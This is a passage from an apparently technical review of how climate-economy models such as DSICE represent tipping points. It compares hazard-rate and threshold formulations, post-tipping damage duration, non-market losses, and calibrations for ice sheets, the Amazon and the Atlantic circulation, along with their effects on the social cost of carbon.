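By the end of the first century at 2 °C, the total chance of tipping is similar in the two models, at 27% for the hazard rate and 31% for the threshold. After another century, it rises to 43% for the hazard rate but stays at 31% for the threshold. These percentages depend on the two calibrations, but the difference in timing would remain under any calibration.

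Stopping warming is worth much more in the threshold model because it removes all the remaining tipping risk at once. At 2 °C, another tenth of a degree of warming brings a 4.4% chance of tipping, but cooling by a tenth would not reduce the risk, because 2 °C has already proved safe. In a version of their model with no delay between emissions and warming, Lemoine and Traeger find that the planner therefore holds temperature constant for most of a century. Temperature starts to fall only once emission cuts are cheap enough to be justified by the ordinary damage they prevent.

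This plateau disappears when they restore the delay. Warming then peaks only after the CO2 concentration has begun to fall, and keeping temperature at its peak would require emissions to rise again, which is rarely worth the damage. So in a realistic climate, a planner who believes in a threshold would seldom choose to hold warming at exactly 2 °C for a century. But governments may still end up doing so, which is why the disagreement between the models matters in practice.

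Cooling, by contrast, protects more against tipping in the hazard-rate model than in the threshold model. With a hazard rate, cooling from 2 °C to 1.5 °C halves the yearly chance of tipping, and cooling to 1 °C removes it. Taking CO2 out of the air therefore protects against tipping as well as reducing ordinary damage. In the threshold model, a temperature that the world has already reached without tipping is known to be safe, so cooling below it does not reduce the risk of tipping.

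The models also give different risks for temporary overshoot, in which warming exceeds a target and later returns to it. Suppose the world spends 20 years at 2 °C before going back to 1.5 °C. Ignoring the short periods of warming and cooling, the extra risk is 2.5% under the DSICE formula and 18% under the threshold model. If the overshoot lasts 200 years instead, the DSICE figure rises to 22% and the threshold figure stays at 18%. This is because risk accumulates over time under a hazard rate but depends only on peak warming under a threshold.

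Climate research suggests that both the height and duration of a temperature overshoot matter. CS-N0W's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a report from a research programme commissioned by the British government, concludes that impacts grow with how far the temperature rises above 1.5 °C and how long it stays there. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2026), in its account of the review that CICERO summarised, also raises concern about small and fairly brief overshoots. Neither the simple hazard-rate model nor the simple threshold model can represent an ice sheet that recovers after temporarily exceeding its critical temperature.

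### The case for a hazard rate

Lontzek and colleagues considered an unknown threshold for DSICE but chose random tipping instead, partly because the climate varies naturally. This variability is a good reason to expect some risk to continue at a constant 2 °C, because every year brings new random swings, but it does not justify a risk that stays the same forever. A system that has survived a century of such swings at 2 °C probably has a threshold well above 2 °C, and a planner who reasoned this way would gradually lower the estimated hazard.

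They also object that a threshold model rules out tipping when the planet cools, which it does in some years. This objection is weaker than it seems. Lemoine and Traeger deliberately leave yearly fluctuations out of the temperature that determines a crossing. The temperature equations in the 2015 version of DSICE contain no random term either, so neither model has natural cooling years in which tipping could occur.

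Their broadest argument is that a hazard rate can be used without specifying the mechanism. An expert who thinks in terms of thresholds can read it as the probability that a system is passing its threshold at the current temperature. Lontzek and colleagues add that their formula is compatible with a threshold model as long as temperature keeps rising.

That is true of any single path, but the planner has to choose between paths. If temperature rises steadily from 1 °C to 3 °C, the DSICE formula gives a 22% chance of tipping when the rise takes one century and 39% when it takes two. No single set of beliefs about a fixed threshold could produce both numbers, because both paths pass through the same temperatures. The formula can therefore represent either a hazard rate or an unknown threshold when a modeller calibrates it to one warming path, but it assumes a hazard rate when the planner uses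 it to decide how fast to warm or where to stop. The Kriegler survey cannot settle which mechanism is right, because it covered only the total chance of triggering each event by 2200.

### Objections to Lemoine and Traeger

Lontzek and colleagues consider both kinds of tipping modelled in *Watch Your Step* physically implausible. They argue that climate feedbacks strengthen gradually as the planet warms rather than switching on in a single year. Methane from permafrost and the seabed might add up to about 10% to warming over a century, whereas even the paper's smallest jump in climate sensitivity, from 3 °C to 4 °C, adds a third to eventual warming. Ice sheets take centuries or millennia to retreat, and they cover too little of the Earth for the loss of their bright surface to have a large, rapid effect.

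Lemoine and Traeger concede part of this, calling their tipping points extreme cases and saying that climate science offers no clear guidance on how to model them. In further work, they add a tipping point that reduces economic output (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014). In any case, the objection concerns what happens after the crossing, and a modeller could easily combine an unknown threshold with the gradual output loss in DSICE.

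Cai and colleagues cite the same model as an example of studies in which tipping has its full impact immediately and the size of that impact is known. The planner does know the size in advance, but only the climate parameter changes at once. The economic loss grows as the extra warming builds up.

Another complaint is that tipping becomes certain at 4.27 °C. The experts in the Kriegler survey thought tipping more likely than not with 4 to 8 °C of long-term warming, but not certain. The upper bound matters less than it appears to, because the optimal path never exceeds 3.33 °C. Lemoine and Traeger point out that the planner would behave the same way if she believed that the threshold was either below 3.33 °C or didn't exist. By their numbers, the chance that it doesn't exist would be 27%. They also try upper bounds from 3 °C to 9 °C. With the lowest bound and a severe tipping point, warming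 peaks just above 2.5 °C, while higher bounds bring the results closer to those of a model without tipping.

### Delays between crossing and collapse

A more serious weakness of the threshold model is that all danger ends as soon as warming stops. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of the Greenland ice sheet. The world may have crossed the ice sheet's critical temperature in the 1970s, or may cross it in the near future, and nobody can tell because the ice responds so slowly to warming. Several economists have therefore added a delay between crossing the threshold and the resulting damage.

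Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, model a delay between the physical change and the hazard rate. Temperature causes the catastrophe indirectly, by driving a second variable, a kind of accumulated stress. The system tips when this stress exceeds an unknown level. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) describes this as a hybrid of the two standard approaches.

To see how this changes the risk of overshoot, suppose that temperature jumps from 1 °C to 2 °C, that stress starts at 1 and closes 2% of its gap to the temperature each year, and that the Lemoine–Traeger prior applies to stress instead of temperature. The chance of tipping is then 10% after 20 years at 2 °C and just over 26% after a century, and it approaches 31% if the temperature never comes down. A short overshoot is therefore safer than a long one, and at a constant temperature the annual risk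 declines gradually instead of stopping at once. Crépin and Nævdal note that in the standard hazard-rate model a catastrophe is either certain to happen eventually or certain not to, while inertia risk allows any probability in between.

Liski and Salanié instead put the delay after the crossing, so that the catastrophe follows after a random interval. They assume that the planner observes the catastrophe but not the crossing. Their "legacy of the past" is the probability that past actions have already set the catastrophe in motion, given that it has not happened yet.

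For the same jump from 1 °C to 2 °C, with the Lemoine–Traeger prior and an average delay of 50 years, the legacy starts at 31%. If no catastrophe occurs, it falls to 14% after 50 years and 6% after a century, and the yearly risk falls from 0.6% to 0.1% over the century. The DSICE formula would keep the yearly risk at 0.25% throughout, and a threshold without delay would make it zero from the start.

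The legacy also affects how much further warming, or any other build-up, the planner should accept. In the case where the planner lets the build-up continue and then stops, the stopping point satisfies

gain from going slightly further = k × [(1 − L) × h × D + L × D′]

Here L is the legacy, h is the chance of crossing the threshold per extra unit, D is the loss from the catastrophe, D′ is the increase in that loss per extra unit, and k is a discount for the delay. When L is zero, the planner worries only about setting off a catastrophe, as in the threshold model. When L is one, the catastrophe will happen whatever the planner does, so the planner tries only to avoid making it worse.

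If cutting emissions does little to limit the loss, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. The catastrophe is probably unavoidable, so it makes sense to enjoy the benefits of emitting before it happens. If cutting emissions does limit the loss, a high legacy calls for sharp early cuts. Emissions may later resume, because the longer no catastrophe occurs, the less likely it is that one is on its way.

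According to Liski and Salanié, hazard-rate models treat the catastrophe as already under way. This fits DSICE only partly. In DSICE, tipping will eventually happen if temperature stays above 1 °C, but the planner can lower the hazard by cooling the planet and remove it altogether by returning to 1 °C. Liski and Salanié's own model excludes this possibility because the planner cannot change the length of the delay.

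*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) assumes that crossing an unseen threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from zero to a fixed level. Guillouet and Martimort emphasise that the same total of past emissions should lead to different beliefs about whether the threshold has been crossed, depending on when the emissions occurred. If most of them came long ago, a long period without catastrophe suggests that the threshold still lies ahead, but if emissions rose only recently, the absence of catastrophe so far is almost no evidence of this.

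Their planner becomes more cautious as time passes without a catastrophe, because survival makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, and caution helps only in that case. In one example, the best action would be 2 if the future did not matter. A planner who knows that the threshold is ahead starts at 0.59, while one who thinks there is a 90% chance of having already passed it starts at 1.85. If no catastrophe occurs, the second planner gradually cuts back and eventually becomes the more cautious of the two. The result depends on the assumption that emissions do no additional harm once the threshold has been crossed, which is doubtful for the climate.

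### Modelling the physics of a tipping point

Some economists model the tipping mechanism instead of assigning a probability to it. *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate* (Titton, 2024) models a feedback in which melting ice makes the Earth reflect less sunlight and warm further. If the total loss of reflectivity is 6%, each concentration of CO2 still leads to a single long-run temperature. At 8%, the model has a bifurcation, a point at which the number of stable states changes. In that case, with 610 parts per million of CO2, warming can settle at either 4 °C or 7.5 °C. Once the planet has moved to the hotter state, CO2 has to fall well below the level that caused the move before the planet cools again.

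Near the tipping point, the climate takes longer to recover from random warm spells. This slower recovery could give early warning to a planner who is unsure how strong the feedback is, but neither the DSICE formula nor the Lemoine–Traeger threshold includes it.

Titton finds that the optimal policy cuts emissions faster when tipping is modelled as a bifurcation than when it is modelled as random. Optimal emissions in the random model look much like those in the case with a 6% loss and no tipping point, and Titton concludes that random tipping may be a poor approximation.

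However, the comparison is weak evidence about DSICE. In Titton's random model, 3 °C of warming brings a 22% yearly chance of a jump in temperature, but each jump is less than 0.1 °C and jumps can happen repeatedly. The DSICE event can happen only once, has a yearly chance of about 0.5% at 3 °C, and reduces output by 10%. Much of the gap between Titton's two policies may therefore be due to the size of the event rather than the use of a hazard rate.

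A bifurcation model also requires a value for the strength of the feedback, which is as uncertain as the threshold temperature. Titton (2026) addresses this problem by studying the cost of Knightian uncertainty, in which the planner can hardly assign probabilities to tipping.

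## How damage builds up to its final level after tipping

A model of a tipping process needs a rule for the losses that follow the trigger. A forest takes decades to die back and an ice sheet takes centuries to melt, so the harm one year after the trigger is much smaller than the harm a century later. DSICE describes this build-up with two numbers, the final damage level and the tipping duration. Both affect the optimal carbon price, because the planner gives less weight to later losses.

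### Three phases and one rule

Lontzek and colleagues model tipping in three phases. Before the trigger, tipping causes no damage. During the transition, the loss grows by the same amount every year until it reaches its maximum. In the final state, it stays at that level forever.

If J(t) is the share of output lost to tipping in year t, the rule after the trigger is

J(t+1) = min{J(t) + Δ, J̄}

Here Δ is the damage increment, J̄ is the final damage level, and the "min" caps the loss at J̄. Before the trigger, J is zero. If D now stands for the tipping duration in years, Δ = J̄/D. The default final loss is 10% and the default duration is 50 years, so the loss grows by 0.2% of output each year. It is 2% after a decade, 5% after 25 years, and 10% from year 50 onwards.

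Under this rule, temperature does not affect the speed of the process once it has started, so the planner can influence only the date of the trigger. After the trigger, the planner can no longer prevent any tipping damage, and the optimal carbon tax drops. This is a strong simplification, since an ice sheet would probably melt faster in a hotter world. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, say that DSICE could easily let the speed depend on the state of the climate, but they keep the speed independent of it. If the speed depended on temperature, the planner would still have a reason to limit tipping damage after the trigger.

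### How the loss enters output

In DSICE, tipping damage and ordinary warming damage both reduce output:

output after damage = Y × (1 − J) / (1 + π₂T²)

Y is output before climate damage, T is warming since 1900, and π₂ is 0.0028388, taken from the 2007 version of DICE. The denominator represents ordinary damage. The table shows the total share of output lost under the default tipping settings.

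| Temperature above 1900 | Before the trigger | 25 years after | 50 years after, and from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.1% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.5% | 7.4% | 12.2% |

If the planet cools from 3 °C to 2 °C after tipping is complete, the world regains a little over 1% of output but never regains the 10% lost to tipping. The total loss at 3 °C is slightly less than 12.5% because tipping removes 10% of the output that remains after ordinary damage.

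The eventual fall in output is larger than J̄, because lower output leaves less to invest and the capital stock shrinks too. In DSICE, output is proportional to capital to the power of 0.3. If the world kept saving the same share of its income, a permanent 10% loss would lower output by about 14% once capital had adjusted. Emissions fall by a smaller proportion, because the model calculates them from output before damage. A tipped economy with the same capital and climate policy emits as much as an untipped one.

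### Why the duration matters

A simple calculation shows how much the duration affects the cost of tipping. Let r be the discount rate minus the growth rate of output, since the loss is a share of a growing economy. Costs can then be measured in years of output at the time of the trigger.

A permanent loss of 1% of output, starting now, costs 1%/r. At r = 2%, that is half a year's output. The transition can be treated as a series of small permanent losses, each starting a little later than the one before. In a short interval ds, s years after the trigger, the permanent loss grows by (J̄/D)ds. Each such addition costs 1/r per unit when it starts, or e^(−rs)/r when discounted back to the trigger. Adding them up over the whole transition gives

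cost at the trigger = (J̄/D) × (1/r) × ∫₀ᴰ e^(−rs) ds = J̄(1 − e^(−rD)) / (D·r²)

The table applies this formula to a final loss of 10%. The costs are in years of output.

| Tipping duration | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 9.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 50 years | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 years | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 500 years | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At a 2% discount rate, a loss that builds up over five years costs almost as much as one that happens at once, but a loss that builds up over 500 years costs 90% less. A 10% loss that takes 500 years to build up is therefore no worse than an immediate loss of 1%.

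For very long durations, the term e^(−rD) almost vanishes and the cost is close to Δ/r², so it depends on the damage increment Δ and hardly at all on the final level. If the loss grew to 20% over 1,000 years instead of 10% over 500, the increment would be the same and the cost would still be about half a year's output. For a slow process such as the melting of an ice sheet, it is therefore more important for an economist to know how much damage is added each century than how high the final level is.

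The right value of r depends on the planner's preferences. Under the Ramsey formula, r is ρ + φg − g, or 1.5% + g with the default DSICE settings. A growth rate of 0.5% gives r = 2%. In the 2007 version of DICE, consumption per person grows by about 1.3% a year this century, which gives r = 2.8% if population is constant. At that rate, the loss from the default tipping event is 1.9 years of output instead of 3.2.

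The duration also determines how much the planner gains by postponing the trigger. Postponing it by a year saves about r times the cost. At r = 2%, this is 10% of one year's output for an instant loss, 6.3% for a 50-year transition and 1% for a 500-year one. Cutting emissions delays the trigger on average by making it less likely in each year, so a slow process should add less to the carbon price than a fast one.

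These figures assume that the loss builds up in a straight line. If the whole 10% arrived suddenly in year 50, the cost at 2% would be 1.8 years of output instead of 3.2. Systems that change slowly at first and faster later would fall in between. Unlike the full model, the calculation also leaves out the shrinking capital stock and the greater value of an extra dollar to a poorer world.

### The 32 cases

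Lontzek and colleagues tested the effect of these choices by solving the full model for every combination of four durations (5, 50, 100 and 500 years), four final levels (2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%) and two hazard factors (0.0025 and 0.0045). The damage increment in these 32 cases ranges from 0.005% to 4% of output a year.

In the default case, the risk of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax for 2005 from $36.7 to $55.6 per tC, an increase of $18.9 per tC, or about $5 per tCO2. This extra tax roughly doubles when the final damage level doubles, in line with the simple formula, where the cost is proportional to J̄. It falls significantly as damage takes longer to reach its final level, and it falls more when the hazard factor is high.

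The total tax more than triples, to over $110 per tC ($30 per tCO2), for a fast, damaging event that Lontzek and colleagues still consider plausible. The most extreme of their 32 cases combines a 20% loss, a five-year transition and the higher hazard factor. In a further run, raising the final loss to 30% brought the tax to about $280 per tC ($76 per tCO2).

In the default case, the extra tax delays the expected date of the trigger from 2214 to 2234, and in the most extreme cases the delay is more than a century. Across the cases, each additional year of delay goes with about $1 more tax per tC, or 27 cents per tCO2. The planner accepts a higher tax to delay tipping longer when the loss is large and comes soon after the trigger.

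The 32 cases vary the final damage level and the duration independently, and Lontzek and colleagues describe each combination as a hypothetical tipping event. The results therefore show how sensitive the tax is to each variable, but not which combination fits the Amazon or Greenland.

### Random stages and an uncertain final level

In the basic rule, the planner knows the final loss and how many years damage will take to reach it. Only the trigger date is random. Cai, Judd and Lontzek make all three uncertain.

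In their version, the climate moves through five stages of increasing damage after the trigger, and the fifth is permanent. Four transitions separate the stages. Each takes a random time that averages Γ/4 years, where Γ is the average length of the whole process. With Γ = 50, each transition averages 12.5 years. The total length has a standard deviation of about 25 years, so the process often takes much less or much more than 50 years.

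The chance of moving to the next stage in a given year is

p = 1 − exp(−4/Γ)

The chance of moving to the next stage in a given year is 1 − exp(−4/Γ), which is 7.7% for Γ = 50. The 2015 version of the paper by Cai and colleagues instead gives exp(−4/Γ), or 92.3%, which is the chance of staying in the same stage. If the model had used that expression for moving on, a process meant to last 50 years would have taken a little over four, and one meant to last 200 years would have been even quicker. The 2017 version has the correct formula. The mistake was almost certainly in the text and not in the code, since the benchmark SCC is practically the same in both versions, $189 per tC in 2015 and $188 in 2017.

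Even the correct formula makes short processes somewhat longer than intended, because the climate can make only one transition a year. With Γ = 5, the chance of a transition each year is 55%, and the four transitions take 7.3 years on average. With Γ = 50, they take about 52 years, so the difference is negligible.

The final damage level is also random, with mean J̄ and variance qJ̄², where q measures the planner's uncertainty relative to the expected loss. It takes one of three equally likely values, which are 2.26%, 5% and 7.74% in the benchmark case (J̄ = 5%, q = 0.2). Doubling q to 0.4 moves the outer two values to 1.1% and 8.9%, while the mean stays at 5%.

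The planner learns which of the three levels applies as soon as tipping starts, and from then on only the timing is uncertain. Cai and colleagues call this a stark simplification. It makes the planner most uncertain about damage before tipping starts, when policy can still affect the risk. In reality, people might not learn how bad the damage will be until decades after tipping starts.

Two simulated futures show how much the outcomes can vary. In one, tipping starts in 2146 and damage reaches its highest possible final level, 7.74%, after 38 years. In the other, tipping starts in 2102 and damage takes 69 years to reach its lowest possible final level, 2.26%. Without any climate policy, the tipping risk adds almost nothing to expected damage (the average over all possible futures) before 2050, but adds about 40% at its peak in the late 22nd century.

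The SCC rises linearly with q. The slope is steeper when the planner is more risk-averse and when the mean loss, J̄, is larger. The mean loss matters because the variance is proportional to J̄², so quadrupling the mean multiplies the variance by 16. With the benchmark preferences, a hazard factor of 0.0025 and a five-year process, raising q from 0 to 0.4 increases the SCC from $132 to $135 per tC when the mean loss is 2.5%, and from $349 to $413 when it is 10%.

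The 2017 results can also be used to check the simple formula. The table gives the SCC for 2005 in dollars per tonne of carbon, with a known final damage level (q = 0) and fairly low risk aversion. Without tipping, the SCC in this version of the model is $94.

| Hazard factor | Final level | Process lasts 5 years | Process lasts 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.5% | 128 | 111 |
| 0.0025 | 10% | 275 | 174 |
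| 0.0045 | 2.5% | 148 | 120 |
| 0.0045 | 10% | 365 | 227 |

Lengthening the build-up of damage from 5 to 200 years cuts the amount that tipping adds to the SCC by 50% to 56%. The planner in these runs is less averse to uneven consumption than in the 32 cases, equivalent to a φ of about 0.67 in the Ramsey formula. This makes r about 1.1%, and the formula then predicts a reduction of 58%. The formula therefore gives a good estimate of the effect of duration, although it leaves out most of the model.

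The formula is less accurate for the final level of damage. Quadrupling the loss from 2.5% to 10% multiplies the extra SCC by about five, whereas the formula predicts four. This is probably because a large loss leaves the world poorer, so each further dollar lost hurts more. The rule that doubling the loss doubles the extra tax is therefore approximate and works best for small losses.

### Losses that arrive all at once

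Many earlier models imposed the whole loss in the year of the trigger, as DSICE did at first. In the version in *Tipping Points in a Dynamic Stochastic IAM* (Lontzek, Cai and Judd, 2012), output falls by 10% at once and never recovers. They describe tipping as a jump to a higher damage curve, which later cooling cannot undo.

Gradual damage is as irreversible as instant damage, so the two differ only in timing. Lontzek and colleagues argue that no part of the Earth system can change instantly and that models with instant losses overstate the carbon price. At r = 2%, the simple formula implies that treating a loss as instant overstates its cost by 5% if the loss takes five years, by 58% if it takes 50, and tenfold if it takes 500. The assumption therefore does little harm when the process is fast, but it is badly misleading for slow processes such as the loss of an ice sheet.

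The hazard rate also changed between the 2012 and 2015 papers, so comparing their policies does not isolate the size of this effect. At 2 °C, the 2012 paper used a yearly tipping probability of roughly 1%, about four times the 2015 default.

### Losses to growth

Tipping could also slow economic growth permanently instead of reducing output by a fixed share. The two kinds of damage look almost the same for the first few decades. Under the default settings, fixed-share damage rises by 0.2% of output a year, which slows growth by about 0.2 percentage points during the transition. After 50 years, the damage stops rising and growth returns to its earlier rate, leaving the economy 10% smaller than it would have been.

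If growth instead stayed 0.2 percentage points lower forever, the loss would be 9.5% after 50 years, 18% after 100 and 63% after 500. At r = 2%, the total cost would be 4.5 years of output, compared with 3.2 for the default. A lower discount rate would widen the gap, because most of the difference arises after the first 50 years. The choice between the two rules depends on what happens long after tipping, so it would be hard to make from a few decades of data.

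In DSICE, the shrinking capital stock temporarily slows growth beyond the direct effect of J. Capital eventually settles on a lower path, and growth recovers.

### Losses of goods that have no market price

Tipping would destroy some things that economic output doesn't include, such as wild landscapes and the health benefits of a functioning ecosystem. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of DSICE in which people value these non-market goods alongside ordinary consumption. Losing them lowers welfare directly, without affecting output or investment.

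The planner's utility depends on a combination of market consumption per person, c, and non-market goods per person, n:

combined consumption = [(1 − w)·c^(1−1/σ) + w·n^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here w is the weight on non-market goods, set at 0.02, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of good can replace the other. With the benchmark value of σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

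combined consumption = 1 / (0.98/c + 0.02/n)

As people grow richer, 0.98/c shrinks but 0.02/n does not, so non-market goods account for a growing share of their welfare. Cai and colleagues set the initial value of n at about a tenth of c. With that starting value, losing 5% of non-market goods lowers combined consumption by 0.9% at the start and by 2.0% once market consumption per person has tripled. In contrast, a 5% loss of output stays at 5% however rich the world becomes.

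Tipping is instant in this version. The yearly hazard is zero up to 1 °C of warming and rises in a straight line to 5% at 4 °C. The optimal carbon tax for 2005 is

- $37 per tC ($10 per tCO2) in the standard model without tipping;
- $45 per tC ($12 per tCO2) when non-market goods are hard to replace, still without tipping;
- $75 per tC ($20 per tCO2) when tipping also destroys 5% of non-market goods;
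- $154 per tC ($42 per tCO2) when tipping destroys 5% of market goods as well.

The last figure is not comparable with the $55.6 per tC in Lontzek and colleagues' default case. It comes from a case where the hazard rises by 1.67 percentage points per degree, almost seven times as fast as in that default, and the chance of tipping by 2100 is about 60% instead of 13.5%. The loss also arrives at once instead of over 50 years.

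The results for non-market goods depend heavily on σ, as the table shows for the 5% loss. Taxes are in dollars per tC.

| σ | Tax without tipping | Tax with tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62 | 342 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 42 |
| 1 | 37 | 38 |

Cai and colleagues attribute the rise from $38 to $75 to the difficulty of replacing non-market goods. That explains only part of the rise, because changing σ while keeping w at 0.02 also changes how much those goods matter from the start. At σ = 1, a 1% loss of non-market goods lowers combined consumption by 0.02%. When n is a tenth of c, the same loss lowers it by 0.17% at σ = 0.5 and 0.39% at σ = 0.4. The planner in the top row of the table therefore values nature far more in 2005 than the planner in the bottom row, before growth has made it any scarcer. Holding this initial importance constant would better isolate the effect of substitution.

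The rule that doubling the loss doubles the extra tax also fails here. With σ = 0.5, non-market losses of 5%, 10% and 20% add $30, $67 and $333 per tC to the tax of $45. Doubling the hazard at 4 °C from 5% to 10% a year has much less effect. It raises the tax only from $75 to $83, probably because tipping then becomes likely whatever the planner does.

Cai and colleagues call their results a numerical illustration and say there is little empirical evidence on σ. Still, the results show that a percentage loss is hard to interpret unless the modeller specifies which goods are lost. With σ = 0.5, losing 20% of non-market goods alone justifies a tax of $378 per tC, slightly more than the $365 per tC justified by losing 10% of both market and non-market goods.

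## Choosing a final damage level and a duration for real tipping points

Lontzek and colleagues tested 32 hypothetical events. To calculate a carbon price for the actual climate, a modeller has to decide how much output the world would lose if, for example, the Greenland ice sheet melted, and how long that loss would take to build up. Climate science is a useful guide to the durations but much less so to the losses. Economists have used figures as high as 30% of world output for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, while others have found that a slowdown would bring a small gain.

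### The complaint about generic catastrophes

In *Incorporating 'catastrophic' climate change into policy analysis*, Kopits, Marten and Wolverton (2014), three economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared the abrupt changes that climate scientists discuss with the catastrophes in economic models. Most of the models used a generic event of arbitrary size that did all its damage at once, whether it stood for a melting ice sheet or a dying forest. They accepted that this work had shown why catastrophes matter, but argued that an event that resembles nothing in the climate system has few specific implications for policy and is a poor basis for an official SCC.

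Modellers have since responded in two ways. Those using DSICE kept the assumed percentage loss but spread it over time, and later gave each part of the climate its own values. Others calculated the loss from a physical effect, such as sea-level rise, instead of assuming a percentage.

### Values for five tipping points in DSICE

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) assigns a duration and a final damage level to each of the five events in the Kriegler survey. The table shows the default values, with the ranges from the paper's sensitivity tests in brackets. The last column gives the result of the simple cost formula for losses that grow linearly, using a discount rate 2 percentage points above the growth rate of output.

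| Tipping point | Duration in years | Final damage, % of world output | Cost at the trigger, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 50 (10–250) | 15 (10–20) | 4.7 (1.0–9.1) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,500 (300–7,500) | 10 (5–15) | 0.17 (0.02–1.2) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 500 (100–2,500) | 5 (2.5–7.5) | 0.25 (0.03–1.6) |
| Amazon rainforest | 50 (10–250) | 5 (2.5–7.5) | 1.6 (0.2–3.4) |
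| El Niño | 50 (10–250) | 10 (5–15) | 3.2 (0.5–6.8) |

Greenland's final damage is twice the Amazon's, but its cost, valued at the time of tipping, is only about a tenth as large because most of the loss comes many centuries later.

Cai and colleagues based the durations on climate models and on past changes in the climate. The Atlantic circulation has reorganised within a decade or less in the past, but a future collapse can take a couple of centuries in simulations, so they chose 50 years. The Greenland ice sheet typically takes millennia to melt in models, but those models cannot account for its recent rate of ice loss. Cai and colleagues therefore extended the range for Greenland down to 300 years.

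West Antarctica can lose its ice faster because much of it rests on ground below sea level. During the warm period before the most recent ice age, the sea rose by more than a metre a century, and the water must have come from Greenland or Antarctica. At a metre a century, West Antarctica's 3.3 metres would take 330 years, so the 100-year lower limit would require considerably faster ice loss.

In simulations, the Amazon dies back over about 50 years. Drought and fire could shorten this to 10 years, and a more resilient forest could last for centuries. In the past, the strength and frequency of El Niño have changed over decades to centuries.

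Cai and colleagues compared the final damage from the two ice sheets by the water they hold. Greenland could raise the sea by about 7 metres, roughly twice as much as West Antarctica, so they gave it twice the damage. They ranked El Niño above the Amazon because it affects farming across much more of the world. They put the Atlantic circulation highest because many people see its collapse as the archetypal climate catastrophe, and they accepted that others would question this choice.

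The percentages leave out the effect of carbon that tipping releases, which the model adds to emissions separately. The model assumes that the Amazon would release 50 billion tonnes of carbon, each melting ice sheet would release 100 billion by flooding permafrost, and a stronger El Niño would release 0.2 billion a year. It assumes no release from the Atlantic circulation.

These choices strongly affect the SCC. Without tipping, this version of DSICE gives an SCC of $36 per tCO2 for 2010. With all five tipping points at their default values, the SCC is $116. Moving all the final damages from the low to the high end of their ranges raises it from $77 to $145, and moving all the durations from long to short raises it from $62 to $145. When both vary together, the SCC ranges from $50 to $166, so tipping adds between $14 and $130 per tCO2.

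Cai and colleagues also tested durations that depend on temperature, with each process taking the longest duration in its range at zero warming and the shortest at 6 °C. Their formula implies that each degree of warming shortens the process by about 40%, and that the default duration applies at 3 °C. The SCC falls to $114 per tCO2 if only Greenland's duration depends on temperature and to $94 if all five systems' durations do. It probably falls because the optimal path stays near 1.4 °C, where Greenland would take about 3,500 years to melt. On a hotter path, the damage would unfold faster.

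### Why the final damage is so hard to defend

Cai and colleagues call final damage "the most problematic and debatable part" of their calibration, because there are very few scientific or economic estimates of the damage from tipping. A modeller can use the sea-level comparison to help set the ratio of losses between two ice sheets, but not to decide whether those losses should be 5% and 10% or 1% and 2%.

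The damage figure for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation shows how studies reuse earlier numbers. Earlier work with DICE loosely linked a collapse to a 25–30% fall in output, comparable to the Great Depression. Cai and colleagues cite Nordhaus's 1994 survey and his 2000 book with Boyer for this comparison. But the survey asked how likely a 25% loss was, not how large the loss from a collapse would be. The Depression is also a weak guide to a permanent loss, since output recovered within about a decade.

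Cai and colleagues then reduced the figure to 15% because a higher one could have made the combined loss from all five events excessive. This precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't provide evidence about the Atlantic.

These percentages are large compared with real economies. The European Union produces about a sixth of world output, so a permanent 15% loss is close to losing its entire economy. The 5% loss for the Amazon is more than twice Brazil's output, and it excludes the carbon from the dying forest. A loss this large would require serious damage far beyond South America, unless the percentage partly represents things without a market price, such as the forest's species. If it does, a model that subtracts it from output misrepresents the loss.

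Cai and colleagues defend their calibration as conservative because expected damage from tipping in DSICE is only 0.53% of output in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200. But those averages are low mainly because the events are unlikely and unfold slowly, and they would be low even if the assumed losses were several times too large.

### Ice sheets and the cost of sea-level rise

Diaz and Keller (2016), in *A potential disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet*, replaced the assumed percentage with a calculation. They added the ice sheet to the 2013 version of DICE, with a hazard that rises with the square of temperature and that they calibrated to the Kriegler survey. After the trigger, the ice sheet raises the sea by a constant amount each year, 3.3 millimetres on average, and takes about 1,000 years to disintegrate. A coastal damage function from the 2010 version of DICE turns the rise into a loss:

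share of output lost = 0.00518·S + 0.00306·S²

Here S is the total sea-level rise in metres. A rise of 3.3 metres gives a loss of 5.0% of output, the same final level as in DSICE.

The two models differ much more in the early stages. A century after the trigger, the ice sheet has raised sea level by 0.33 metres and the loss is about 0.2% of output, compared with 1% in DSICE. The loss is smaller because the melting takes twice as long as the transition in DSICE and the first metre of sea-level rise does less damage than later ones. At a discount rate 2 percentage points above the growth rate, the present value of all the losses at the trigger is about 0.05 years of output, a fifth of the DSICE figure.

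The same function gives a final loss of 18.6% for Greenland's 7 metres, almost double the DSICE value. Yet if the ice melted at a steady rate over 1,500 years, the cost at the trigger would be about 0.08 years of output, less than half the DSICE figure, because so much of the damage would come at the end. A modeller could therefore raise the final damage and still obtain a lower carbon price.

This also helps to explain the result in Nordhaus's *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet* (2019), which joined an economic model to a small structural model of the ice sheet. Nordhaus found only a small effect on the SCC because the ice melts slowly and the damage is far in the future. DSICE gives a similar result, despite its assumed 10% loss. Cai and colleagues note that discounting removes most of Greenland's own damage, but its meltwater still matters in their model because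 it makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely.

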